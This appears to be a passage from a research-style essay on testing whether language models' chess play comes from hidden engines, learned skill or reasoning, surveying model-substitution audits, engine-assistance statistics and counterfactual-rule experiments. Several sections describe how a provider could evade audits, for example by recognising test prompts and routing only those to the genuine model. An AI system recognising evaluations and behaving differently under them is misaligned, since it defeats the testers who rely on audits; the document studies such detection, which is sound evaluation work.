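| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 |

GPT-6.2 Astra had no rating there yet. Gemini 4 Carbon's 600-point lead over GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct gives it an expected score of 97% under the Elo formula. Current models have therefore clearly overtaken the model that started the suspicion, though the exact lead is uncertain because few games were played. Claude Fable 5.2's rating interval overlaps with the older model's.

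Newer models reach these ratings only when they reason before moving. Three years after its release, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was still the highest-rated model that answers without reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash was rated 1866 with medium reasoning and 328 with minimal reasoning, below the 400 that the leaderboard assigns to random legal moves. GPT-5 similarly dropped from 1085 to 201, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 1174 to 7, although the Claude figures come from only a few games. Pleiss and colleagues tested these models, mostly at the settings where they play worst.

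If an engine were choosing Gemini's moves, the model shouldn't lose 1,500 points when its reasoning is limited, unless it could use the engine only while reasoning. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* attributes how language models play chess to pattern recognition and "intuition", which narrow down the moves worth considering, and describes the Gemini models' written thoughts as strategic reasoning. The drop suggests that Gemini 3 Flash plays poorly on pattern recognition alone, at least when it has to answer almost immediately.

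## Engines called as tools or reached by hidden routing

The version of ChatGPT that ordinary users get can also write and run programs. *ChatGPT is about FIDE 1600* (Anand S, May 2026) describes a trial in which a program chose the moves. Anand S asked ChatGPT, using GPT-5.5 with extended thinking, to play Stockfish at increasing levels. ChatGPT won at levels 0, 1 and 4, drew by stalemate at levels 2 and 3, and lost from level 5 upwards. When asked how it had played, ChatGPT replied with something like "I wrote a Python program that plays chess using a fixed policy", meaning a set rule for choosing a move in each position.

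Anand S then told ChatGPT to try to beat Stockfish at level 6. ChatGPT was to get each of Stockfish's moves, analyse it and return its own move, instead of using a fixed policy. After a few attempts, it won in 39 moves, giving up a rook to force checkmate three moves later. Anand S concluded that it played at a FIDE rating of about 1600.

If ChatGPT's account is right, the first set of results measures how well GPT-5.5 can write a small chess engine, which is a programming skill. It's less clear what chose the moves in the later win. ChatGPT's analysis of a move could still have involved running code that searches ahead. ChatGPT also had to fetch Stockfish's moves, so it seems to have been operating its opponent and might have been able to use Stockfish to choose its own moves. Anand S published the game but no record of the code that ChatGPT ran, so readers can't check ChatGPT's account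 against a log.

The rating of 1600 is doubtful in any case. A player with a 25% chance of winning each game has a 68% chance of winning at least one game in four. Anand S rated level 6 of eight at about 1650, but Stockfish's own skill setting runs from 0 to 20, according to the code of *rshogi-core 0.1.4*, a shogi program that copies it. Lichess has its own levels, and a reply in the forum thread *How does stockfish level 2 work in lichess?* equates its level 2 with a skill setting of −5. GPT-5.5 is rated below 700 on the Lichess-anchored leaderboard at every level of reasoning, so running code may account for much of ChatGPT's better result.

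### What each kind of engine leaves behind

ChatGPT wrote its own engine. A developer can also give a model an existing engine as a tool, or the company that runs the model can attach one without telling anyone, as people accused OpenAI of doing. These arrangements leave different traces:

| Source of the engine | Records | Tokens and response times | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes it | The code and each run of it | Many tokens for the program, then few per move | The code, if the service displays it |
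| A developer supplies it as a tool | A request with the position and a reply with the move | A short request each turn, plus the engine's thinking time | Every request, if the tool runs on the user's own computer |
| The provider attaches it silently | The provider's internal logs | Whatever the provider reports, with little extra delay | Only the move |

Testers can largely rule out the first two arrangements by querying the model through its API, the interface that programs use to send it requests, without giving it tools or a way to run code. This doesn't rule out an engine on the provider's side.

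Response times and token counts can reveal some kinds of hidden routing. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited resellers that offer unofficial access to well-known models. They tested 24 endpoints, each a particular model sold by a particular reseller, on two sets of questions. In 35% of the 48 comparisons, response times varied more than twice as much as on the official service. A reseller switching between models or retrying failed requests could cause this variation, but the response times don't show which happened.

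A chess engine would be harder to notice. Stockfish needed only 0.05 seconds per move to solve every mate puzzle in the KinGPT study. On one of the question sets that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used, the official GPT-4o-mini service's response times had a standard deviation of more than two seconds, which would easily hide such a short delay.

Token counts might be a better clue. If an engine supplied the moves and the language model did no reasoning, the count should stay about the same as positions got harder. GPT-5 instead used about five times as many tokens on random boards as on familiar ones. But the counts would also look normal if a provider let the model reason as usual and replaced only its final move.

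### Comparing samples of output

Researchers have developed statistical tests for the closely related suspicion that a company sells access to one model but runs another. The approach goes back to *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024). An auditor sends the same prompts many times to the suspect service and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

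The version that worked best for Gao and colleagues scores the similarity of two answers by counting the places where they have the same token. The distance between samples A and B is then

(average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

Suppose the trusted model answers a chess position with Nf3 60% of the time and d4 40% of the time, and each move is a single token. Two of its answers agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If the suspect service always plays d4, its answers always agree with each other and agree with the trusted model's 40% of the time. The distance is then 0.52 + 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.72. For two copies of the same model, it would be 0. To check whether chance could explain a distance, the auditor can pool all the answers, randomly split them into two groups many times, and count how often those groups are at least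 as far apart as the original two.

Gao and colleagues tested this with 25 prompts that asked models to continue Wikipedia passages. With an average of ten answers per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models with compressed weights or a hidden watermark in their output. It detected every model swap except within Meta's Llama family, where it detected about three quarters. They then audited 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models and found that the answers from 11 had a different distribution from those produced by Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

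The test could also detect fine-tuning on a subject unrelated to its prompts. After Gao and colleagues briefly trained a small Llama model on computer code, the test detected the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia passages more than half the time. The test might therefore detect that a model was permanently fine-tuned for chess even if the prompts have nothing to do with chess, but with such prompts it would not detect an adapter that switches on only for chess.

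In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when a provider tries to avoid detection. When only 20% of the answers came from a compressed copy of the model, the test caught the substitution about 5% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method was reliable against a determined provider.

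They considered token probabilities a stronger signal than text, but using them requires a trusted copy of the model and a provider that reveals the probabilities. The most secure option was special hardware that certifies which code and weights are running. In a test with 64 simultaneous requests, this hardware reduced the number of tokens generated per second by less than 3%. If the certificate covered all the software that handles a request, it would also reveal an attached chess engine, but providers would have to agree to offer the hardware.

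Zhang, Jiang and colleagues later measured the error rates of two tests on six endpoints they had set up, three honest and three with a substitute model. The test from *Model Equality Testing* missed 18.67% of substitutions and wrongly flagged honest endpoints 4.67% of the time. LLMmap, a fingerprinting method that tries to identify a model from its answers to selected questions, missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time. Of the 24 resold endpoints, 11 failed the LLMmap test.

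Audits have since become cheaper and more sensitive. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose from short lists of options such as letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they tend to choose, and 50 answers to each of five prompts are enough for an audit. The researchers tested all 240 ordered pairings of 16 models and detected most substitutions reliably. For the four models they examined in more detail, more than 99.5% of the decisions were right, and each audit cost 0.3 to 4.8 US cents.

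The method also reacts to harmless changes. It flagged GPT-6 Sol every time Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but made large changes to its instructions, such as telling it to prefer the last option. They also say a mismatch isn't enough to tell whether the provider swapped the model, added a tool or changed something else. They leave the problem of services that recognise audit requests to future work.

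An audit for a hidden chess engine has to use chess prompts, because routing that affects only chess leaves answers about colours or Wikipedia unchanged. It also needs a trusted reference, and only OpenAI provides GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. An auditor could use the service's own earlier answers as the reference, as Gao and colleagues suggest for detecting changes over time. That might reveal an engine added later, but not one that was there from the start.

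If a service reports token probabilities, an auditor could compare them with how often it returns each move. If the model gives Nf3 a probability of 60%, it should play Nf3 in about 60 of 100 samples at temperature 1. If an engine overrode the model's choices, the move frequencies would not match the reported probabilities, unless the provider also invented probabilities to match.

### Agreement with an engine's first choice

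Chess officials face the same problem when they suspect a human player is using an engine. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) developed formulas that estimate a player's strength from the quality of their moves instead of their results. Regan's later system for detecting cheating compares how often a player chooses the engine's top-ranked move with how often players with the same rating normally do.

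Normal rates of agreement with an engine rise only gradually with rating. Regan (2025), in *Arbiters Corner April 2025*, reports that players rated 1400 match Stockfish 16's first choice on about 39% of moves, those rated 2100 on about 50%, and those rated 2800 on about 61%.

Match rates also depend on the positions, since some have an obvious best move. Regan (2013), in *Statistics and Analytics in Chess*, gives the example of Mikhail Tal and Anatoly Karpov, who shared first place at Montreal in 1979. Tal had the highest match rate in the tournament, 61.6%, and Karpov the lowest, 49.9%. Much of the difference came from their positions, for which Regan's model predicted match rates of 56.8% for Tal and 51.0% for Karpov.

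The full test therefore estimates, for each position *i*, the probability *r*ᵢ that a player of the given rating finds the engine's first choice. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, give the score it produces:

*z* = (number of matches − sum of *r*ᵢ) / √(sum of *r*ᵢ(1 − *r*ᵢ))

Over 400 moves with *r*ᵢ = 0.5 each, the expected number of matches is 200 and the standard deviation is 10, so a player with 250 matches has *z* = 5. Regan regards *z* = 2.5 as the minimum for statistics to strongly support other evidence, and *z* = 5 as the level at which statistics alone might justify a verdict. These thresholds are high because cheating in person is rare, perhaps one player in 10,000. At that rate, even a 99.9% accurate test would flag about ten innocent players for every cheat.

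It isn't obvious which rating to use for a language model. A human suspect usually has a rating from earlier games, but a model's rating comes from games in which the suspected engine may already have been helping. An auditor could instead estimate the rating from the moves alone. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* does this for the Montreal tournament and gives 2625 ± 155 for Karpov and 2730 ± 185 for Tal. With margins this wide, an auditor would need many games to notice a discrepancy between a model's moves and its results.

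A full-strength Stockfish would still be easy to detect behind a model that was supposed to play like a club player, but a weakened one would not. Keren (2026) explains in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* that Stockfish at reduced strength considers several moves and randomly favours some of the weaker ones. Its moves therefore often differ from the full-strength engine's first choice, and its match rate can fall into the normal range for a club player.

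A weakened engine's mistakes may still not look human. In the forum thread on Lichess's level 2, a user complains that Stockfish could have checkmated in one move with its rook but moved the rook to a different square on the same file. Comparing a model's moves with human moves might expose a weakened engine that comparison with Stockfish misses. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did well on such a test. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues couldn't run the same test on OpenAI's chat models because their method depended on continuing a PGN record.

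An engine that imitates people, such as Maia, could pass both comparisons. Maia learned from human games, and its developers left out search because search made its predictions worse. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports that the original Maia networks predicted human moves 46% to 52% of the time, and that each did better than every version of Stockfish and Leela tested. Maia also shares some human weaknesses. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) found that, like people, it prefers captures and checks more than Leela does, though it showed no particular reluctance to move pieces backwards.

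Newer imitators can also use the earlier moves of a game. *Otter* (2026) reports that its model, which does this, predicted about 55.6% of human moves in rapid games, compared with a published 53.25% for Maia-2, which uses only the current position. A hidden imitator of this kind might play worse after an absurd game history, so Carlini's experiment with two histories is weaker evidence against it than against a hidden Stockfish.

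Match rates are also poor at detecting occasional help. Keren had two copies of Stockfish play each other at a strength of 1500 and let a full-strength copy choose a few of White's moves. Help at one well-chosen point per game raised White's average score from 0.51 to 0.71, and help at two raised it to 0.82. Help at five random points raised it only to 0.585. If a player makes 400 moves over ten games and gets help with two per game, the help adds at most 20 matches. In the earlier example, 20 more matches would raise *z* by 2, which isn't enough on its own to reach even the lower threshold.

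Turk and Polson point out that *z* uses only the total number of matches, not which moves matched. They propose measuring whether a player's accuracy rises just after positions become difficult, as it might if the player consults an engine at those moments. In simulated matches of up to 60 games, their test detected 98% of heavily assisted players, typically after 14 games, but almost none of the slightly assisted ones. They built the pattern that the test detects into the simulation, and nobody has yet shown that the test works on real cheaters or on language models.

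### When the notation is the trigger

A tester who suspects a hidden engine might rewrite a game in an invented notation, for example by numbering the squares from 1 to 64, to see whether the model understands chess without the familiar text. If the provider's software sends a game to Stockfish only when it recognises PGN, the rewritten game wouldn't reach Stockfish. The language model would have to choose the move alone and might play badly.

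A drop in strength after a change of notation could occur with or without a hidden engine, because learned chess skill can also depend on the format, as GPT-3.5-turbo's did. The test is more informative if the model keeps playing well, because that counts against an engine that only PGN input triggers.

Testers can avoid this problem by keeping the format fixed and changing the content, as Carlini did with the absurd game histories. Those histories were also ordinary PGN records, so software that checked only the notation would have passed them to the engine just like the real games. The model played worse after them, which is evidence against this kind of trigger.

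A tester could also change the content through the heading, keeping the moves and layout the same but replacing two grandmasters rated 2800 with two beginners rated 900. Acher's alternative heading was too small a change to test this. If play got worse under the beginners' names, that would be evidence against an ordinary engine, but not against one that imitates humans and adjusts to the players' ratings.

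Software could also check each game and use the engine only when the game looks normal. A tester could look for such a filter by starting with a natural game and adding odd moves one at a time, always ending in the same position. A filter with a fixed threshold should cause a sudden drop in strength when the game becomes too strange, whereas a language model that gradually lowers its estimate of the players' skill should usually get worse more slowly. The tester would need many samples at each step and would have to examine each game separately, because different games would trip the filter at different points, and the average could decline smoothly even if every game had a sudden drop.

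## What each test can and cannot tell apart

Each test so far can count against some of the four explanations for how a model plays chess, but none can tell all four apart. The table shows what each explanation predicts in its simplest form. It assumes that an external engine is one like Stockfish, which receives only the current position and can play only ordinary chess, and that a specialist component is a chess language model that reads the same text as the main model. Within a row, cells with the same letter have the same predicted result.

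| Test | External engine | Specialist component | Learned chess skill | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered history (same position, absurd earlier moves) | Equally strong play (a) | Weaker play (b) | Weaker play (b) | Equally strong play (a) |
| Random positions | Only legal moves, still strong | Weaker play, more illegal moves (a) | Weaker play, more illegal moves (a) | Mostly legal moves, after much more reasoning |
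| Mirrored or rotated boards | Matching answers (a) | Contradictory answers (b) | Contradictory answers (b) | Matching answers (a) |
| Changed rules, explained in the prompt | Play by the old rules (a) | Play by the old rules (a) | Play by the old rules (a) | Play by the new rules |
| Narrow baseline (a small chess-only model takes the same test) | May score as well (a) | May score as well (a) | May score as well (a) | May score as well (a) |
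| Internal probes and interventions | Editing the model's internal board doesn't change the move | Disabling the chess parts harms only chess (a) | Disabling the chess parts harms only chess (a) | Disabling them also harms similar tasks |
| Output auditing against a trusted copy | Mismatch (a) | Mismatch (a) | Match (b) | Match (b) |

A specialist component and learned chess skill would produce the same result in every row except the last. Outsiders can't tell the two apart in a closed model unless they have a trusted copy of it.

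Altered histories and mirrored boards can't distinguish an external engine from general reasoning, because both work from the position. Changed rules can, unless the engine also supports the variant. Altered histories and changed rules are therefore useful together. A model that plays equally well after an absurd history but ignores a new rule is behaving like an engine. If it plays worse after the absurd history and ignores the new rule, it probably relies on chess training, wherever that training is stored. If it plays equally well after the absurd history and follows the new rule, it is probably reasoning.

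The narrow baseline has the same predicted result in all four columns because it tests the puzzles rather than the model. It is still worth running first because it shows which puzzles a narrow program can solve.

Real results will often fall between the columns' predictions. A model that reasons in writing still gets its candidate moves partly from learned skill, so an absurd history might lower its performance by 10 percentage points when pure imitation would lower it by 30. The predictions in the specialist column also depend on the component's design. A network that takes only the board as input, like DeepMind's, would play equally well after either history, as an engine would.

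Engines can also give inconsistent results on mirrored boards. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which Stockfish did this when searching ten half-moves deep, and a repetition in which deeper searches made it much more consistent.

### Swapped knights and bishops

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on 11 familiar tasks and on "counterfactual" versions that changed an assumption behind each task, such as adding in base 9 instead of base 10. A model that has learned a general procedure should do about as well on both versions if they are equally hard.

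Their chess task swapped the knights and bishops in the starting position. The pieces still moved as usual, and the new arrangement is one of the 960 in Chess960. The models didn't have to choose a move. They read an opening with two moves by each side and answered whether all the moves were legal. For example, this opening is legal in ordinary chess:

`1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6`

After the swap, White's knights start on c1 and f1, and neither can reach f3 in one move. White could play 2. Ng3 instead, which is impossible in ordinary chess.

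Wu and colleagues describe a set of 400 openings, half of them legal only with the normal arrangement and half only with the swapped one. Guessing would score 50% on either version. The results with a prompt that asked the models to think step by step were:

| Model | Normal arrangement | Swapped arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.2% | 48.9% |
| Claude 1.3 | 60.2% | 50.4% |
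| PaLM-2 | 48.5% | 51.2% |

With 400 openings, the standard error of a score near 50% is 2.5 percentage points, so all four results on the swapped version are consistent with guessing. Only GPT-4 did much better than guessing with the normal arrangement. The other three scored between 48.5% and 60.2% on it, so we can learn little from their results about whether their chess knowledge carries over to the swapped version.

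Wu and colleagues checked whether each model had understood the instruction by asking where the knights and bishops started. GPT-4 had understood it, answering correctly all 120 times with either arrangement, but knowing where the pieces stood didn't enable it to work out which moves were legal.

The design can also reveal whether GPT-4 ignored the swap. Every opening that is legal with one arrangement is illegal with the other, so a model that judged the swapped version by the normal arrangement would get the answers backwards and, at GPT-4's usual accuracy, score only about 12%. GPT-4's score of 53.6% therefore looks more like confusion than a habit of applying the normal arrangement. This inference depends on the openings matching their description, and the one swapped example printed in the paper doesn't, because its moves, `1. e4 e6 2. Nfe2 Nc5`, are illegal with both arrangements.

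Some counterfactual tasks have a shortcut, which Wu and colleagues also discuss. If a logic problem replaces "dogs" with "headphones", a model can change the word back and solve the familiar problem. Exchanging the letters for knight and bishop doesn't work the same way, because the two pieces move differently.

The experiment is evidence about how well GPT-4 knew the rules, but not about whether it contains a hidden engine, because the prompts asked for a "yes" or "no" rather than a move.

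### Changed rules and newer models

The four models in that study are long out of date. Nobody appears to have published the same test on models from 2025 or 2026, though researchers have run related tests.

The closest experiment used atomic chess, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 played much worse under the new rules. *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* used 200 positions, half from ordinary games and half from atomic ones. In each position, the best move under ordinary rules is a severe blunder under atomic rules. This is a good way to choose positions because the old best move is still good after many rule changes, so a model that kept choosing moves by the old rules could still score well.

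The same choice means that every position could mislead anyone with ordinary chess habits, including a strong human player. The models would probably lose less in typical atomic chess positions. More reasoning reduced their losses, as one would expect if they were working out the new rule's effects instead of recalling them.

*RetroChessBench* (2026) keeps the rules of chess but requires the model to reconstruct how a given position arose, including which pieces have disappeared and whether any pawns were promoted. A hidden engine would be of little use because engines search forward for good moves. GPT-6 Astra, set to high reasoning, tried each task twice without tools and twice with the ability to run code. It failed all four attempts at five of the tasks that required it to construct a game. *RetroChessBench* selected its tasks partly because models had failed them, so these failures don't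 give a general success rate.

*Game Arena* (2026) describes a much milder change, in which language models start from the 20 most popular two-move openings on Lichess in one version of its chess contest. This adds variety, but popular openings can't show how well a model plays unfamiliar chess.

### Measuring the effect of an absurd history

The following figures are invented. Suppose a model solves 60% of 500 positions when each follows a natural history, and 30% of 500 positions when each follows an implausible one. The gap is 30 percentage points, and its standard error is

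√(0.6 × 0.4/500 + 0.3 × 0.7/500) = 0.03, or 3 points

The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 24 to 36 points. An engine that uses only the position would produce an expected gap of zero, which is ten standard errors below the measured gap, so chance can't explain the difference.

This calculation treats the two sets of positions as independent. It is better to use the same 500 positions in both conditions, since neither set can then happen to be easier. Suppose the model solves 170 positions only after the natural history and 20 only after the implausible one. The gap is still (170 − 20)/500 = 30 points, but the standard error falls to

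√(170 + 20 − (170 − 20)²/500)/500 ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 points

The result also limits how often a strong engine could have chosen the moves. The model solved 30% of the positions with implausible histories, so an engine that would solve 95% of them could have chosen the move in at most 0.30/0.95, or about 32%. The engine could still have chosen more of the moves in positions with natural histories, if something in the text activated it.

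Finding no gap is less conclusive. With 500 separate positions in each condition, the standard error of the gap can reach 3.2 points, so a measured gap of zero is compatible with a real gap of about 6 points. A tester who expects a small effect needs more positions or the paired design.

### When the new version is harder

A change of rules can lower a model's score simply because the new game is harder. One way to allow for this is to give an engine the same positions under both sets of rules. In another invented example, with 500 positions in each condition, a model falls from 70% to 35% under a new rule. An engine that has the new rule built in falls from 95% to 90%. The part of the model's drop that exceeds the engine's is

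(70 − 35) − (95 − 90) = 30 points

with a standard error of about 3.4 points. If the engine's drop measured the added difficulty correctly, difficulty would explain 5 of the model's 35 points, and the other 30 would be due to its trouble with the new rule.

But a strong engine is not a very fair control, because its score is so close to perfect that even a much harder game can lower it by only a few points. The engine's odds of success fell from 19 (95:5) to 9 (90:10), a factor of about 2.1. If the model's odds had fallen by the same factor, its score would have dropped from 70% to 52.5%, leaving only 17.5 points of the drop unexplained. There is no obvious reason to prefer one calculation to the other, so a tester should report both.

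A weakened engine that solves about 70% of the ordinary positions would avoid most of this problem, because it would start from the same score as the model. If its score fell to 55%, the model's extra drop would be 20 points. The two might still fail on different positions, so the tester should also check that they fail on roughly the same ones.

Engines of any strength also have the advantage that programmers have built the rule into them, so they never misread or forget it, while the model has to apply a rule it has just read. Testing an engine can show how much harder it has become to find a good move, but not how hard it is to learn the new game from a paragraph of text. People who know ordinary chess and read the same paragraph would be a better control for that.

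Not every engine can play every variant, either. Standard Stockfish can't play Horde, for example, so Mészáros and colleagues had to use Fairy-Stockfish. If a tester uses one engine for the old rules and another for the new ones, a difference in the engines' quality can be mistaken for a difference in how hard the two games are.

The same problem arises outside chess. Webb et al. (2025) describe a dispute over puzzles in which a model has to continue a pattern of letters. GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and critics argued that the models had been imitating similar puzzles from their training data. But a shuffled alphabet means extra work even for a good reasoner, who has to look up the order of the letters instead of recalling it.

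### A procedure for outside testers

An outsider can combine these tests in the following order. Before starting, the tester should write down how large a gap will count as evidence, so that the results can't influence that choice.

1. Query the model through its API without tools or the ability to run code. Record the model version, the reasoning setting and the number of tokens in each answer.
2. Try several prompts and formats on a separate set of ordinary positions, then use the best one for all the tests that allow it. The model should play much better than a program that picks legal moves at random, or its score will have little room to fall.
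3. Give the same positions to a random player, a weak engine and, if possible, a small network trained only on that kind of task. Where these programs do well, make a second version of each position by moving one piece so that the familiar answer fails.
4. Show the model at least 500 positions after both a natural and an absurd history, with the same heading and layout. Count illegal moves, legal but wrong moves and unfinished answers separately.
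5. Test unfamiliar positions that match the ordinary ones in difficulty. Pleiss and colleagues suggest rare but reachable positions with the same material and number of legal moves. The proportion of positions with a check should match too, since models so often overlook checks.
6. Mirror or rotate the positions, and use a deep engine search to confirm that each pair is equivalent. Count refusals as failures.
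7. Change one rule, explain it in the prompt, and ask a few simple questions to make sure that the model has understood it. Choose positions where the old best move is now bad, and give them to a weakened engine that supports the new rule.
8. If a trusted copy of the model or its token probabilities are available, compare them with the service's answers to chess prompts.

How a tester counts refusals can change the result considerably. In the rotation test, GPT-5.1 had by far the largest average gap between its two evaluations, 2,531 centipawns. But the averages included only pairs in which a model gave ordinary scores to both positions. GPT-5.1 did so in 366 of the 500 pairs and DeepSeek's model in only 32, so DeepSeek's average left out most of its failures. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of all pairs on which a model is consistent.

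A low score also may not mean that a model can't do the task. In Wu and colleagues' study, GPT-4 got only 38.6% of two-digit sums in base 9 right with a step-by-step prompt, but 88.4% when the prompt included 16 worked examples. Similar examples might help a model with a new chess rule, so it would be worth adding them before concluding that the model can't apply the rule.

### A shorter procedure for developers

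A developer who has the weights and the training data can answer some of these questions directly.

1. Run the model's weights on a computer with no network connection and no chess programs. If the moves match those of the public service over many positions, an external engine isn't choosing them. Check for adapters or separate networks that load only for some requests.
2. Search the training data for game records, FEN lines and puzzles, and remove any test positions that appear there.
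3. Disable the parts of the network that matter most for chess, then those that matter most for similar tasks, and apply the double-dissociation criterion.
4. Train smaller versions of the model with and without the chess data, and compare their play after both have read the rules.

The training comparison is the most expensive step, but the developer may not need to retrain the largest model. Marosi and Antal withheld particular skills during training and could predict the delay in larger models from the delay in smaller ones. In one experiment, they left replies to check in the game text but didn't train the model to predict them. A network with 64 million parameters then put about 48% of its probability on moves that would be legal only if the king were not in check, compared with 2% for a normally trained network.

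The developer has to remove the chess data thoroughly, because a model can recover a withheld skill from very little data. After Marosi and Antal restored training on replies to check, their chess models reached the target level with less than 1% of the data that an untrained model needed. The share rose to between 3.1% and 7.5% when they included the steps needed to restart training. A few thousand games left in forum posts could spoil the comparison.

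Quick recovery might also mean that the skill was easy to learn. To test this, Marosi and Antal invented a second rule by shuffling the names of the moves, so that each correct reply to check became a different, arbitrary move. The amount of data untrained networks needed to learn each rule differed by at most 6%. Networks that already knew the rest of chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the shuffled rule as for the real one. The real rule was therefore easier for them because it fitted what they already knew, not because it was simpler.

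### Testing for other shortcuts

These methods can test for other suspected shortcuts if the task has clear rules, a reliable way to grade answers, and variants about as hard as the original.

Clear rules matter because a tester has to change one and know the new right answer. Computer programs suit this because anyone can check the answers by running them. Python counts the items in a list from 0, and Wu and colleagues invented an otherwise identical language that counts from 1. When GPT-4 was asked to reason step by step and give the output of short programs, its accuracy was 73.5% in Python and 24.8% in the new language.

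Keeping the difficulty constant is usually the hardest condition to meet. One approach is to compare variants that are about equally hard but differ in how common they are. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 82.3% of two-digit sums right in base 8 and only 23.4% in base 9. Carrying digits is no harder in base 9 than in base 8, but programmers use base 8 far more often. The 59-point difference is therefore better evidence that GPT-4 relies on familiar material than the drop from base 10 to base 9 would be alone.

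Another approach is to change only the facts. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) asks questions about a database, then changes the entries to contradict what a model may remember, while keeping the wording of each question and the steps needed to answer it the same. GPT-5.4-Mini's score did not fall on questions that required looking up a single entry, but it fell by 18.9 percentage points on those that required the longest reasoning, so a test with only simple questions would have missed the drop. According to the paper, a small drop means little for a weak model, because its score on the original database may already be too low to fall much further.

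Many important tasks don't meet these conditions. If a tester suspects that a model marks essays mainly by length, they can check for that particular shortcut by padding an essay and seeing whether its mark rises. But essay marking has no rule that the tester could replace with another, and human markers often disagree about the right mark. If the model's marks became less accurate on an unusual kind of essay, it would be hard to tell whether the model had relied on a shortcut or the essays were harder to judge.

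## What a narrow chess skill means for capability evaluation

People who test AI systems usually treat a chess score as a sign of something broader, such as how well a model plans. This can lead them to mistake a specialised skill for a general one, or to conclude that a model lacks an ability when the format of the test hid it.

### One model overrated, another underrated

One set of experiments contains a clear example of each mistake. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) had 13 language models play more than 800 games. For comparison, they included a program that picked legal moves at random and Maia-1100, a network that imitates players rated about 1100. They also trained Qwen3-8B, a small general model, for chess. Most models received a list of the legal moves with each position because they couldn't play effectively without it.

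A chess skill that fails when the list is removed from the prompt is a poor basis for predicting how a model would plan anything else. With the list, the chess-trained Qwen3-8B was rated 1776 within the arena, above GPT-4.1 at 1686 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 1654, though the margins of error overlap. Someone who treats chess as a planning test might conclude from these ratings that this small model plans at least as well as the other two. Without the list, its rating fell to 1472, below the random player's 1524. None of its 16 games without the list reached checkmate. It won seven because its opponents failed to produce a legal move, and lost nine because it failed to produce one itself, after six moves on average. Liu and colleagues accept that the model may still depend on memorization.

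Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate a model. GPT-4.1 solved 7.2% of 1,008 Lichess puzzles when the prompt listed the legal moves and 15.9% when it didn't. The difference of 8.7 percentage points is about six times its standard error, too large to be due to chance. An evaluator who used only the prompt with the list, which seems more helpful, would have measured less than half the solve rate that GPT-4.1 reached without it.

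Liu and colleagues suggest that the list can lower puzzle scores because models often answered at once when they had it, and analysed the position first when they didn't. But their two named examples, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3, solved slightly fewer puzzles without the list, so this can't be the whole explanation. The list also didn't hurt GPT-4.1 in full games, where its rating without the list was 1623. No single prompt was best for every model, or even for one model on both kinds of test.

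Their best-known result, that no model beat Maia-1100, should be read with similar care. Maia-1100 won all 44 of its games, but only seven of the language models played it, for four to eight games each. OpenAI's o3, the strongest of them, lost all eight. If a player has a chance *q* of avoiding defeat in each game, its chance of losing eight in a row is (1 − *q*)^8, which stays above 5% until *q* reaches about 31%. The games therefore show that Maia-1100 was stronger, but not by how much.

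The format of the answers explains only a little of this result, since 40 of Maia's 44 wins ended in checkmate. It mattered more across all of o3's games, where the arena's software couldn't read 51.1% of o3's attempted answers and six of o3's 13 losses were forfeits. Liu and colleagues presented the work at the ACL conference in July 2026, but they tested models from 2025. They rate Maia-1100 at about 1600 on public chess sites, and the best models of late 2026 have ratings above 2000 on a scale tied to Lichess.

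### Whether chess training spreads

Liu and colleagues write that their chess training also improved the model's coding, mathematics and logical reasoning. If so, a chess score would deserve more weight as a sign of general ability. They ran six tests from outside chess on the original Qwen3-8B and on the chess-trained version. For comparison, they also trained a copy on mathematics alone:

| Test | Original model | After chess training | After mathematics training |
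|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 25.9 | 48.0 | 28.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 18.6 | 19.3 | 21.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25.2 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 41.3 | 39.8 | 42.4 |
| CruxEval (predicting what code does) | 73.3 | 72.3 | 77.5 |
| DROP (questions about a text) | 85.2 | 83.6 | 85.5 |

Only the gain in logic is convincing. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the 0.7-point gain in mathematics is a fifth of one problem. The LiveCodeBench score didn't change, and the other three scores fell slightly.

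The claim about coding depends on other versions of the model, which went through the first stage of chess training and were then trained on a mixture of subjects. The version whose mixture was mathematics and code scored 28.2 on LiveCodeBench, and the version whose mixture also included chess scored 30.5. The scores are consistent with a set of 131 problems, in which case the difference is three problems.

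The logic puzzles describe a row of houses and give clues about who lives in each. The success rate on medium-sized puzzles rose from 12.1% to 55.4%, far too large a change to be due to chance. After the training, the model's answers became longer and more systematic, and it checked its conclusions against the clues. It could have picked up these habits from worked reasoning on almost any subject, so the improvement doesn't show that it learned to plan from chess and applied this to the puzzles.

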